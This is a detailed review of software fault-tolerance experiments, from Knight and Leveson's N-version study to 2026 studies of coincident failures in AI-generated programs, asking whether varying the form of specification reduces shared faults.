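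Knight and Leveson believed that none of the shared faults came from an ambiguity, inconsistency or gap in the specification. If so, a second form of specification could have helped only by leading some programmers to a different method. For example, a formula might define three points as lying on a line when the triangle between them has zero area. Programmers who followed it would have had no angle to miscalculate, but the formula would also have prescribed the calculation for all of them.

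### The dispute with Avizienis

Avizienis and several of his former students objected that the experiment had not followed the N-version method properly. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the programming casual and the acceptance tests too few. They also thought the problem was too small to allow much diversity, since its specification was six pages long. In their own study, six teams had written flight control software in six languages from a 64-page specification. The critics had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting those programs.

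Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because a voter compares outputs. In their own experiment, many coincident failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. They could find no published failure rates for the six-language study, and no evidence that anyone had tested its versions for independence. They also pointed to a later NASA experiment with 20 versions, whose development method was closer to the one Avizienis recommended. Its researchers, who included one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

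They cited an experiment by Shimeall and Leveson with eight program versions, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused the correlated failures. They attributed this to test writers being likely to make the same mistakes as programmers. If so, a test suite is a less independent form of specification than it appears, because its author may overlook the 180-degree case just as the programmers did.

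The reply shows that nobody should calculate a system's reliability by assuming that its versions fail independently, but not that a stricter process would make no difference. Bishop lists eight similar faults among Knight and Leveson's 27 versions, compared with two among the six versions of the six-language study and two among twelve versions of a later flight control program. This is only weak evidence that the stricter process helped, because the problems and numbers of versions differed. *Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined the faults in the 27 programs in detail and concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to prevent correlated failures. A different form of specification may be more than a minor difference, but the experiment did not test this because all 27 students worked from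 the same specification.

### Three specifications of an airport scheduler

In an experiment published in 1983, John Kelly and Avizienis varied the language of the specification. The program, an airport scheduler, was specified in English, in PDL ("program design language", a structured text between prose and code), and in OBJ, a formal language that defines operations by the equations they must satisfy. Programmers produced 18 versions, an average of six per language.

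Slivinski, Broglio and colleagues (1984), in *Study of Fault-Tolerant Software Technology*, a survey for NASA, report that the versions gave good results on between 35% and 95% of 100 test cases. When the experimenters combined the versions into every possible group of three, the votes went as follows:

| Outcome of the vote | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Two good versions outvoted a bad one | 27.1% |
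| Two bad versions outvoted a good one | 2.4% |
| All three versions gave an incorrect result | 0.1% |

On these figures a wrong answer won the vote about 2.5% of the time, and the survey calls the gain in reliability substantial. Knight and Leveson's reply reports much worse results from the same experiment. In their table the average version fails on 27% of the cases and the average group of three on 20%, so voting hardly helps. They concede that the comparison with their own programs may be unfair, because the 100 cases may have been chosen to be difficult.

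The two accounts must measure different things. If the three outcomes in the survey covered every vote in which any version was wrong, the average version would have been wrong in (27.1 + 2 × 2.4 + 3 × 0.1) / 3 = 10.7% of cases, far below 27%. The most likely explanation is that the two accounts define failure differently. Knight and Leveson count a failure whenever two or more of the three versions are wrong, even if their wrong outputs differ. The survey's 2.5% probably includes only the votes in which wrong versions agreed with each other and won. If so, another 17.5% of votes had neither a correct majority nor a wrong winner.

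The rate of undetected errors would be 2.5% for a system that can shut down safely when its versions disagree. The 20% figure is the better measure for a system that always needs an answer, and it would also apply to a two-position output like the relief valve's, where wrong versions always agree.

Together, the two accounts also suggest that most of the versions failed on some of the same test cases, whichever of the three languages their specifications were in. If the average version is wrong 27% of the time, the average group of three contains 0.81 wrong versions. Exactly one version is wrong in 27.1% of votes and at least two are wrong in 20%, so all three must be wrong in about 14% of votes and exactly two in about 6%. If versions failed independently, all three would be wrong in only about 2% of votes. If each language had six versions, only 60 of the 816 possible groups, or 7%, would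 have come from a single language. Even if those groups had failed on every case, they would account for only about half of the votes with three wrong versions, so the rest must have come from groups that mixed languages. This calculation relies on rounded figures from two secondary accounts, and on the explanation above for why they differ.

Neither account compares groups that mixed languages with groups that did not, which would directly test whether varying the specification helped. Knight and Leveson mention that Kelly and Avizienis found 21 related faults, but again do not divide them by language.

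They also object that the three specifications' independence was "syntactic only", because the same person wrote all of them. Avizienis himself later described the three texts as "derived together", and contrasted them with another project's two specifications, which came from independent efforts. If the writer of the specifications misunderstood what the airport needed, the same misunderstanding could appear in the English, PDL and OBJ versions. The experiment can therefore show the effect of giving programmers different notations, but not the effect of having different people interpret the requirement.

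### Specifications that contain the design

The PDL specification of the scheduler was 73 pages long, although the finished programs averaged only about 300 lines of code. Knight and Leveson attribute the length to the amount of design information in the specification. Someone describing a scheduler in a language such as PDL tends to lay out procedures, data structures and the order of the steps, which a programmer can then turn into code piece by piece. The programmer has fewer decisions to make, which prevents some mistakes, but all programmers who use the specification end up with much the same design. If that design handles some input badly, all their programs are likely to fail on it.

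The six-language flight control study is an example of this. Knight and Leveson quote its researchers admitting that the specification fixed the algorithms for basic operations exactly, that programmers generally implemented each figure by following it from top to bottom, and that one part of the logic was overspecified. Although written in six languages, the versions had nearly the same design and differed mostly in programming style, such as whether a procedure received its data as parameters or read them from global variables. Knight and Leveson were not surprised that comparing such similar programs exposed few identical faults.

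Both sides of the dispute agreed that a specification should leave the method open, but voting makes this difficult. The flight control programs had to produce certain intermediate results for the system to compare, which dictated how programmers divided up the calculation. The system also repaired a failed version by replacing its internal values with values from the others, which works only if all versions keep the same internal variables. When some programmers added variables of their own, the versions disagreed, and the researchers proposed a rule against such "underground" variables. Versions written from a formula and from a reference model would face similar restrictions if a system had to compare more than their final outputs.

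Design information reduces diversity less if each specification contains a different design. An early experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, used this approach in 1977 for a program that estimated how temperatures change across a region. The organisers specified three algorithms and gave one to each team. They kept the four best programs, and Chen and Avizienis wrote three more. According to Slivinski and colleagues, the organisers arranged these seven programs into twelve groups of three and ran 32 tests on each group, 384 cases in all. All three versions were right in 290 cases, one was wrong in 71, two were wrong in 18, and all three were wrong in five.

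The average version was therefore wrong in about 10.6% of cases. Three independent versions with that failure rate would produce two or more wrong answers in about 12 of 384 cases, and the experiment had 23. The comparison is rough because the twelve groups reuse the same seven programs, some of which were surely better than others. Still, it suggests that prescribing different algorithms left many coincident failures. Different algorithms also don't help when every programmer forgets the same case, and Slivinski and colleagues warn that N-version programming may not be effective if programs fail mainly because functions are missing from them.

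Changing a specification's notation can alter the resulting program even when all the notations are formal. McVittie, Yamamoto and Kelly (1992), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Effect of Formal Specifications on Program Diversity*, compared nine versions of a communication protocol written from specifications in three formal languages. They started from experimental evidence that the syntax and semantics of a specification language can greatly affect the program written from it. A project might therefore obtain different designs without including a prose specification, but those designs could still fail on the same inputs.

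### A reactor trip system from three countries

The Project on Diverse Software (PODS) came closer to industrial practice. Bishop, Esp and colleagues, in *PODS* (1986), simulated the normal development of a reactor trip system, which shuts down a nuclear reactor when its power rises too high. Britain's Safety and Reliability Directorate acted as the customer and wrote the requirement, and teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program for it. Simcox explains that the English team worked informally from the customer's text, while the other two first translated it into X-SPEX, a formal specification language. The English and Finnish teams programmed in Fortran and the Norwegian team in assembly language.

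After all three programs had passed a common set of acceptance tests, the researchers ran them on the same inputs and investigated every difference in their outputs, a procedure called *back-to-back testing*. About 600,000 test cases exposed seven faults. None came from a mistake in the original programming, though the programmers introduced two more faults while making corrections. Bishop attributes all seven to omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. Simcox attributes six to the customer's specification, which he calls ambiguous or incorrect, and one to the formal specification. They agree that five of the faults occurred in only one version and two were common to two versions.

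The five isolated faults show that an unclear requirement does not always mislead every team. Usually one team guessed wrong and the other two guessed right, and the resulting disagreement between versions led the researchers to the unclear passage. The two common faults were also found, because in each case the third version behaved differently. For those two faults, a majority vote in service would have worked less well than comparing the versions' outputs, since the two wrong versions could have outvoted the correct one.

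Both common faults were in the Norwegian and Finnish versions, the two that had gone through X-SPEX. This is consistent with the idea that teams using the same form of specification tend to share faults. But if each common fault had been equally likely to fall on any of the three pairs of teams, both would have fallen on this pair one time in nine. Simcox does not say whether the two teams wrote one formal specification or two. If they shared one, its author's interpretation may have caused the common faults, rather than the notation.

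A follow-up project gives some evidence that programs can share requirement faults even when their specifications use different notations. The researchers took early versions of the English and Finnish programs, which contained 15 and 13 known faults, and modified them so that each fault could be switched on separately. They then measured how often each of the 195 pairs of faults caused both programs to fail together. In Simcox's summary, about 80% of the pairs behaved independently or nearly so, almost 15% produced simultaneous failures, and 5% never failed at the same time. Bishop reports that most of the strongly correlated pairs came from known problems in the requirements specification. One program was built from an informal text and the other from a formal one, so the same problems must have reached both despite the difference in form.

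Back-to-back testing cannot expose a mistake that leaves all the versions in agreement, so the seven faults include only those that caused disagreement. The follow-up project repeated the testing and found 31 of the 33 distinct faults. The researchers then compared the newly corrected programs with the originals, which they had regarded as perfect, and found that the originals shared a fault caused by an incorrect acceptance test. Every program had to pass the same acceptance tests, so a mistake in a test could affect them all, just as a mistake in the requirement could.

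### Shared ambiguities and two ways of removing them

The NASA experiment that confirmed Knight and Leveson's result produced 20 programs from a single specification. Knight (1986) reports in *A Second Generation Experiment in Fault-Tolerant Software* that the organisers originally hoped to test whether fault-tolerant software is more reliable than ordinary software that costs the same. They could not afford enough versions for a fair test, so they measured independence and the reliability of N-version groups instead. Graduate students at four universities worked in pairs to write programs that computed an aircraft's acceleration from a set of sensors, some of which might be faulty.

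*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, a study of the resulting programs, found 61 distinct faults. It classed seven as similar faults, meaning that they appeared in several versions, up to 14. Most of the seven were trivial and proper testing would have caught them, but two were difficult, and ambiguities in the specification had caused both. The researchers calculated that back-to-back tests of pairs of versions could have eliminated about 90% of all the faults, but that even groups of five would have detected only four of the seven similar ones.

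They believed that a more formal notation, stricter unit testing and better measures of the test data could together have prevented most or all of the similar faults. They made this judgement after looking at the faults. The experiment did not compare notations, because every team received the same specification.

Unlike the two difficult faults, the shared faults in Knight and Leveson's experiment apparently did not come from the specification. The clarity of the specifications may explain the difference. Knight and Leveson's had already been used in one experiment. According to Bishop, the NASA teams asked an average of 150 questions each, compared with 11 per team in a later flight control experiment. If so, the amount a project could gain from a second form of specification would depend heavily on how unclear the first one is.

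Faults in a specification are also more likely than programming faults to survive testing. Bishop describes an experiment with reactor trip software at KFK, a German nuclear research centre, where three versions contained 104 faults, 12 of which came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed about 91% of the other faults but only two of the specification faults, so 10 of the 18 remaining faults came from the specification. In ten cases, two of the three versions had the same fault.

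Common faults made voting much less effective for the NASA programs. According to Bishop, the average group of three still failed a quarter as often as a single version. Knight and Leveson's reply, citing an earlier report on the experiment, gives a thirtyfold improvement, from a failure rate of 0.006 to 0.0002. The groups also varied widely. Depending on the operating mode, 60% to 80% of them masked every failure, while a tenth reduced the failure rate by 20% or less.

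Some coincident failures in this experiment had no common fault. Two programs contained different mistakes in the module that decides which sensors are faulty. Either mistake could make a program use too many or too few sensors, and both tended to do so when a sensor's status changed, so the programs failed together. Clearer wording would not have separated these failures. A different specification form might have prevented one of the mistakes, but handling changes in sensor status would still have been the hard part of the task.

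C. V. Ramamoorthy and his colleagues had tried a more direct way to find ambiguities, proposed for nuclear reactor safety systems and summarised by Knight and Leveson. Two independent specifications are written in a formal language, and mathematical techniques then check whether they are consistent with each other. Developers can correct any inconsistency or misreading this reveals by changing a few lines of a document, before anyone writes a program. The method also answers the objection to the airport scheduler, because the two specifications express separate interpretations of the requirement.

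The check works only if both specifications are formal, and it misses any mistake that both authors make or copy from the requirement. Knight and Leveson note that the experiment assumed its two versions were independent and treated any output they agreed on as correct. It could therefore have missed errors common to both.

The other remedy was to keep one specification and manage it better. In the six-language study, a coordinator sent every correction to all the teams. Bishop counts only two common faults related to the specification out of 93 faults. One came from illegible text, and the other occurred because a team did not act on a change to the specification. The organisers tightened their procedures, and in the next experiment no specification faults remained after acceptance testing. The testing was also more extensive, so the procedures may not fully explain the improvement. Still,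 a project that can clear up ambiguities this way has less reason to write additional specifications. One risk is that a coordinator who misunderstands a question will send the wrong answer to every team.

### Better notation or different notations

Bishop reviewed two experiments that used more than one specification, the airport scheduler and PODS. He concluded from them that relatively formal notations reduced the faults caused by incomplete and ambiguous specifications. The benefit of using different specifications was much less clear to him, which is why he had doubts about common design faults and equivalence.

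If formal notation is simply better, it makes sense to use it for every version. Littlewood and Miller's inequality guarantees that a mixed pair is at least as good as the average of the two unmixed pairs, but the better unmixed pair may still beat it. Suppose that versions written from a formula are ten times as reliable as versions written from prose on every input. Two formula versions would then fail together a tenth as often as one formula version and one prose version, so replacing a formula version with a prose version for diversity would make the system worse. Prose helps only if the formula causes mistakes that prose would prevent. Translation into logic can cause such mistakes, as with the PODS fault that Simcox traces to the formal specification.

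The risk of non-equivalence is practical, because someone has to decide whether each disagreement is a fault. When the follow-up to PODS compared its programs, one of the last two discrepancies was a small difference in computation within the specified tolerance. The other might not have been a fault, since the program's behaviour followed from a reasonable interpretation of the specification. Both discrepancies arose from a single customer requirement. With four separately prepared specifications, engineers would probably have to investigate many more harmless disagreements.

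Bishop also noted that when several teams use a specification, more people study it, which tends to reveal inconsistencies, ambiguities and omissions. But if the specification clearly states the wrong requirement, the teams will produce software that conforms very well to it. He therefore thought it might make more sense to introduce diversity at a higher level, with protective systems that work on different principles.

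Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, reviewed such choices for the British nuclear industry and found no statistical evidence that would let a project rank them. Using two specification languages reduces common failures only if the languages lead people to make different mistakes, these mistakes cause different faults, and the faults cause failures on different inputs. An experiment that found this effect for one system would not show that it holds for another. Littlewood and Strigini nevertheless advised projects to adopt any difference that looks useful, costs little and has no evident side effects. They listed separate development first, ahead of any difference in method.

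The programs in these experiments were small. Knight and Leveson studied programs of 327 to 1,004 lines and acknowledge that programs of this size cannot reveal the many faults that large systems have in the connections between components. Most of the programmers were students, but experience did not obviously prevent shared failures. One of Knight and Leveson's participants had more than ten years of professional practice, yet this participant's program failed on some of the same inputs as the program of a student who had none.

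The main limit of these experiments was the small number of versions for each form of specification. PODS had one version from informal text and two from formal specifications. McVittie and colleagues averaged three for each language, and the airport scheduler experiment averaged six. If versions written from one form fail on an input with probability 0.1, there is a 53% chance that none of six versions will fail on it, and a 73% chance that none of three will. Such an input would usually have caused no failures in these experiments, so they could show little about whether different forms make different inputs hard.

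## Experiments measuring shared failures among AI-generated versions

AI generators could supply the hundreds of versions per specification form that the experiments with human teams lacked, but no published study appears to have given them different forms of specification and counted how often the resulting versions fail on the same inputs. Derek Jones, who writes Shape of Code, noted in June 2026 that people often suspect a shared specification of causing common mistakes, but that he knew of no published studies on this.

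The closest experiments each lack one part of this design. Three studies from 2026 counted coincident failures among AI-generated programs, but they varied such things as the model, its temperature (the randomness setting), the programming language or the wording of the instructions, rather than the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) compares different kinds of input but reports success rates, which don't show whether failures coincide. A few other studies changed the problem statement or the notation and checked whether the errors changed too. The fault analyses in these studies also give some idea of which shared failures a second form of specification could have prevented.

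### How often AI-generated versions fail together

Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor experiment with coding agents in place of students. They used 23 models across five agent systems and had each model write one program in each of Python, Rust and Pascal, for a total of 69. Every agent received the original prose specification, 15 examples of inputs with their outputs, and a finished routine for comparing two real numbers within a tolerance. Because every agent received the same mix of prose, tests and a fragment of a reference model, the experiment cannot show what each contributed.

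Of the 69 programs, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs. Of these, 27 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently at the same rates. Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and had each group vote by majority. The average group failed on 130.99 inputs, compared with 387.44 for the average single program.

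These totals have a simple explanation. The published counts all fit the following breakdown of the 21 faulty programs: 18 fail on the same 419 inputs, two others fail together on 10 inputs, and the last one shares no failures with any other program. A group of three then fails if it contains at least two of the 18, which is true of 5,406 groups, or both members of the pair, which is true of 46. That makes 5,452 groups, exactly the number that failed at least once in the experiment. (By Shape of Code's recalculation, the coincident failures within each language are slightly more numerous, at 424 to 426 instead of 419.)

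Voting hardly helps on the 419 inputs. A randomly chosen program fails on them with probability 18/48, or 37.5%, and a randomly chosen group of three fails with probability 31.3%. About four fifths of the threefold improvement in the average comes from outvoting the isolated failures of one very poor program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, more than all the other programs combined.

Nogueira and colleagues covered many more tasks: 224 programming-contest problems, with twelve models, five languages and three ways of prompting. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. To measure overlap between two of the remaining programs, they took the number of tests that each one fails, $F_i$ and $F_j$, out of a total of *T*. If the failures fell on tests at random, the expected number of shared failures would be $E_{ij} = F_iF_j/T$. With $O_{ij}$ for the number actually observed,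 the overlap score is:

$Z_{ij} = \dfrac{O_{ij} - E_{ij}}{\sqrt{\text{Var}_{ij}}}, \qquad \text{Var}_{ij} = \dfrac{F_iF_j(T-F_i)(T-F_j)}{T^2(T-1)}$

For example, if two programs each fail three tests out of ten, chance would give 0.9 shared failures on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If they fail the same three tests, the score is (3 − 0.9)/0.7 = 3. If they share only one failure, the score is about 0.14, close to the 0 expected by chance.

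The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures align more closely on difficult inputs. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the maximum score rises with the number of tests. Two programs that fail exactly the same tests out of $T$ score $\sqrt{T-1}$, which is 3 for the ten ordinary tests per problem and about 4.4 for the average of 20.6 edge cases. As shares of these maximums, the averages are roughly 0.68 and 0.77.

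Shared failures also reduced the benefit of voting among versions. The study's measure of this, *redundancy effectiveness*, is the improvement that voting achieved divided by the improvement it would have achieved if the versions had failed independently. It was 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five, so adding two more versions recovered almost none of the missing benefit. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one version to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The effectiveness calculation assumes that all tests are equally hard, which probably exaggerates the shortfall.

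Almeida and colleagues studied pairs of programs, where a pair fails only if both programs fail. They took three problems from an online programming contest site, gave 14 models the site's text word for word, and compared the resulting programs with thousands that people had submitted to the site years earlier. For each pool of programs, they divided the average failure probability of one program by that of a pair. If programs failed independently, this ratio would be one over the failure probability of a single program, or 100,000 for programs that fail once in 100,000 inputs.

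Both human and AI pairs did far worse than that. At that failure probability on the problem "Factors and Factorials", pairs of human programs were 2,093 times as reliable as a single program, and pairs of AI programs were 1,206 times as reliable. AI pairs did better than human pairs on "3n+1". In pools where a single program failed once in ten million inputs, pairing still improved reliability about 11,500-fold for AI programs and 1,900-fold for human programs, though independent failures would have given a ten-million-fold improvement. Almeida and colleagues warn that figures for such reliable pools depend on very few faulty programs and can be inflated when one kind of fault dominates.

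### What changing the model, language or prompt achieves

Nogueira and colleagues compared groups whose members all had the same model, language or prompting strategy with groups that mixed at least two:

| What the group shares or mixes | Three versions: same | Three versions: mixed | Five versions: same | Five versions: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
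| Prompting strategy | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The figures measure redundancy effectiveness. Changing the model has the largest effect on it, and changing the prompt has almost none. Overlap scores followed the same pattern on ordinary tests. They were 0.36 higher for programs from the same model than for programs from different models, but only 0.03 higher for programs from the same prompting strategy than for programs from different strategies.

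The last row of the table is not evidence against varying the specification, because the three prompting strategies differed only in their instructions, even though a specification also reaches an AI model as part of its prompt. One strategy asked directly for a program, another told the model to reason step by step, and the third asked for an unconventional solution. The problem statement stayed the same, so no model received a fact, an example or a definition that another lacked. Nogueira and colleagues also chose contest problems because their statements are precise and unambiguous, and they removed six that allowed more than one correct output. The problems therefore had few ambiguities for a second form of specification to expose or settle, which is part of how it is supposed to help.

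The result is evidence against the simpler approach of giving every generator the same text and asking some of them to be original. The prompt for unconventional solutions did not name anything to avoid, so it is still untested whether forbidding a particular algorithm would work better.

The benefit of mixing models depends heavily on which models are used. The pair with the least overlap, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached an effectiveness of 0.59 in groups of three and 0.69 in groups of five. But the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 mini, had a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 of GPT-OSS alone. Mixing models for diversity may therefore produce a worse system than using the best model alone.

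Stronger models also had less overlap with other models than weak ones did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found the opposite for multiple-choice questions, where errors were more correlated between accurate models, and between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. The studies may disagree because they measured overlap differently. The multiple-choice study counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong, and it acknowledges that better models may be drawn to wrong options that are closer to the truth. A program can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, and in Nogueira and colleagues' data the weaker models often shared simple mistakes that the strongest models avoided. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), which reviews other work on correlated errors, cites another study in which errors in generated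 code clustered. In that study, mixing models made the results more robust but did not make it safe to assume diversity.

The three studies had different results on whether mixing programming languages reduces shared failures. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, 81 of the 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs. Nogueira and colleagues found a modest benefit from mixing languages. Almeida and colleagues found a much larger one for the problem "3n+1". In pools that failed once in 20,000 inputs, pairing a C++ program with a Java program improved reliability 44,378-fold, compared with 4,790-fold for two AI programs drawn without regard to language. Independent failures would give a 20,000-fold improvement, so the mixed pairs failed together less than half as often as independent programs would. On their third problem, "Factovisors", pairing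 the same two languages gave a 349-fold improvement in pools that failed once in 10,000 inputs, compared with 817-fold for human programs.

One possible reason is that using different programming languages keeps versions from sharing some kinds of mistake but not others. A programmer who misremembers a piece of geometry will write the same wrong calculation in any language, whereas a mistake in reading input or calling a library may occur in only one. Varying the form of the specification would have to reduce shared mistakes of the first kind to offer something that changing the language does not.

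Almeida and colleagues also varied the temperature. As they raised it from the lowest setting to the highest, the number of valid programs for "Factovisors" fell from 3,723 to 1,964, but the valid programs were more diverse, and a pair at the highest setting was 4.73 times as reliable as a single program. For "Factors and Factorials", a pair was about 1.15 times as reliable as a single program at every temperature. More randomness apparently helps little when nearly all the programs have the same fault.

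Pairing an AI program with a human one produced much larger gains. For "Factovisors", in pools that failed once in 100,000 inputs, such pairs improved reliability 407-fold, compared with 212-fold for two human programs and 119-fold for two AI programs. The improvement for mixed pairs was 1,251-fold when the AI programs came only from commercial models, but 167-fold when they came from open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run). People and models worked from the same problem texts, so these gains came from their tendency to fail on different inputs. A second form of specification would need to have the same effect, but the experiment gives no reason to think that changing the form would change which inputs a model fails on as much as replacing the model with a person did.

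### Which shared faults another form might have prevented

A geometrical fault almost certainly caused the 419 shared failures in Ron and colleagues' experiment. Two of the fifteen launch conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, but the smallest circle that *contains* them can be much smaller. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. This was the only fault in the Rust programs, and programs in all three languages failed on the 419 inputs.

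The requirement was already clear, so a clearer statement would not necessarily have helped. A formula could express the condition that all three points lie within the given distance of a single centre, but this would only restate the prose, and the generator would still have to work out how to check it. A formula that treated flat triangles separately would have prevented the fault, but only by giving the generator the algorithm.

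Tests could have helped if their author had thought to include a flat triangle. The 200 random acceptance tests were too few, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has only an 8% chance of failing at least one of them. Comparing the program with a correct reference model on 10,000 random inputs would expose the fault about 98% of the time. A reference model would therefore have been the most reliable of the four forms here, provided that the developers used it for comparison as well as giving it to the generator.

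The remaining faults divide up quite differently:

| Fault | Programs that shared its failures | Would another form have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Circle through three points instead of the smallest circle around them | 18 | A formula perhaps not; tests or a reference model if they cover flat triangles |
| Angle compared from the opposite side | 2, probably | A reference model, or a formula that includes the rounding rule |
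| Distance to a line segment instead of to an infinite line | None | Any of the three, since each can make the difference explicit |
| Missing check that a condition applies at all | None | A formula with explicit preconditions, or one test |
| Wrong formula for the radius of a circle | None | A formula that states the correct one, or tests |

The angle comparison is the only one of these that Ron and colleagues attribute to an ambiguity. The specification is unclear about whether a program should measure the interior angle and compare it with slightly less than 180 degrees, or measure the angle on the other side and compare it with slightly more. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they can give different results in borderline cases because the specification's routine for comparing numbers allows a tolerance proportional to the size of the numbers. An ordinary mathematical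 formula would not have removed the ambiguity, because it ignores rounding. The faulty versions came from one Gemini model, and it is debatable whether they were wrong, since the oracle also had to choose one interpretation.

The table suggests that the case for the four-form proposal is weaker than it appears. A second form would most obviously have prevented the faults that no two programs shared, but a majority vote already masks those. It is much less clear that a second form would have prevented the fault that caused nearly all the damage.

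The paper's abstract links many of the coincident failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and its list of contributions traces most errors to weaknesses in the specification. The fault analysis supports difficulty as the cause much better than weaknesses in the specification. The dominant fault is a wrong implementation of a clear requirement, and Ron and colleagues describe most of the smaller faults as implementation errors. If the breakdown above is right, the ambiguous angle explains only about 10 of the 429 coincident failures.

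Unclear requirements probably had a larger effect in Almeida and colleagues' data. In the "3n+1" problem, a program receives two whole numbers, *i* and *j*, and must find the longest of certain number sequences that start between them. The 5,000 tests had *i* from 1 to 100 and *j* from 1 to 50. About 43% of the human programs failed on 3,725 of these tests. That is exactly the number of pairs in which *i* is larger than *j*, so these programmers had evidently assumed that the smaller number would come first. The same number of tests were hard for the open-weight models. The commercial models failed on them only about 2.5% of the time, possibly because their training data included the problem, which has been online for years along with many discussions of it.

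A different form of specification could have helped here. One test with the larger number first would have made the requirement clear, and so would a formula that uses the minimum and maximum of *i* and *j*. But someone would have had to write that test or formula. A translator who shared the programmers' assumption would write "for every *n* from *i* to *j*", and the formula would be precise but contain the same mistake.

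In "Factors and Factorials", the AI programs failed on almost every input. More than a fifth of the commercial models' programs failed on 98 of the 99 tests, while human programs mostly had failure rates between 5% and 20%. Almeida and colleagues suggest that the models did not produce the exact output layout that the oracle required. A reference program or tests with complete outputs would specify the layout, but a formula about prime factors normally would not. In practice, a developer would notice such a fault at the first test run, before the versions went into service.

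Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs from 15 problems by hand and found that different symptoms often had the same cause. In a problem about which cells of a grid connect to one another, 34 faulty programs produced 16 different patterns of failure, but most of them relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, rather than its layout. Unrelated faults can also produce the same symptoms, as the human experiments showed, so counting coincident failures and counting common causes can give different results.

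Another group of programs ran out of time on large inputs. Of 254 such programs, 209 came from four of the twelve models, and the strongest models wrote none. A formula relating outputs to inputs has no time limit, so it would not have prevented these failures. A slow reference program might well have led to more of them, but a test with a large input would have caught them.

### Changing the problem statement or the notation

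Some experiments have tried to make a model's errors less correlated by changing the form in which it receives or expresses a problem. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025) asked what kind of agreement is the best evidence that a program is correct. They generated programs for 175 contest problems, paired each program with another output from the same model based on a changed version of the task, and measured how often the program was correct when the two agreed.

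Translating the problem into Chinese and generating new programs from the translation made little difference. The models tended to make the same mistakes in both languages, which suggests that a second prose specification with the same content would add little. Asking for the inverse program, which recovers an input from an output, worked much better. Agreement with an inverse was better evidence of correctness than the best alternative, by about 16 percentage points. This is presumably because an inverse usually requires a different algorithm. Since an inverse performs a different task from the original program, it can check a version but cannot replace it in a vote.

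For GPT-4o, the best alternative was a formula the model wrote to describe correct outputs. It gave stronger evidence that a program was correct than a second program written from the same prose did, which mildly supports mixing forms of specification. But 15% of the formulas that accepted at least one program did not distinguish right programs from wrong ones. One task was to select at least as many black balls as white. The program selected equal numbers, and the separately generated formula made the same mistake, so it accepted the program. Even the inverse method sometimes failed in this way, often because the model had solved the inverse problem by calling its own solution to the original problem.

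A later study measured the effect of notation on its own terms. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, asked models to translate prose tasks into formal specifications. An algorithm first constructed two small formal languages for each task, designed so that the structure of a specification written in one could not simply carry over to the other. The researchers then looked at pairs of wrong specifications and counted how many were equivalent, meaning that both contained the same error:

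| Set of tasks | Both in the ordinary formal language | One in each constructed language |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (short programming tasks) | 25.23% | 21.88% |
| LiveCodeBench (contest problems) | 10.07% | 5.72% |

This experiment comes closest to a direct measurement. The reduction is about an eighth on the easier tasks and over two fifths on the harder ones, but identical errors remained in more than one pair in five on HumanEval+. The comparison includes no pairs written in the *same* constructed language. Those languages contained ready-made fragments of earlier attempts, so the vocabulary may have changed the errors even without any difference between the two languages. The experiment also tested how models translate prose into specifications, whereas the four-form proposal would have them write programs from specifications.

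In one example, a task asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, but does not say what to do if the word to be rotated is empty. Eight of ten specifications in one constructed language required the answer "false" for that case, while all ten in the other required "true". When the same model had used the ordinary formal language, 13 of its 22 valid specifications required "true" and only two required "false", so a vote would have hidden the omission. Changing the notation altered how the model handled the missing requirement, and comparing the results from the two constructed languages would have shown an engineer what the task left out. The researchers came across this single case while inspecting results by hand, so it does not indicate how often this happens.

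Showing generators existing code seems to pull them towards one interpretation. Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, describes a program that counted disagreements between two satellite catalogues. The program misread the satellite status codes and reported 932 disagreements instead of about 220. Rovai showed the code to three AI models and asked for an independent second calculation. Of 75 attempts, 72 repeated the wrong count. When the prompt also contained the catalogue's own definitions of the codes, 29 of 30 attempts still did so. The evidence comes from one program and one misunderstanding, but it suggests that generators should not receive a reference model alongside another form of the requirement, because they may follow the code rather than the text.

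Models can produce different programs from a reference model. In *Galápagos* (2024), models rewrote existing programs to protect against faults in compilers, the tools that turn source code into machine instructions. A poster by Ron reports that they produced 600 variants of 30 programs, that 170 of these variants were equivalent to the originals, and that the method protected against three known compiler bugs. The method keeps only variants that behave as the original does, so it would preserve any fault in the original's behaviour.

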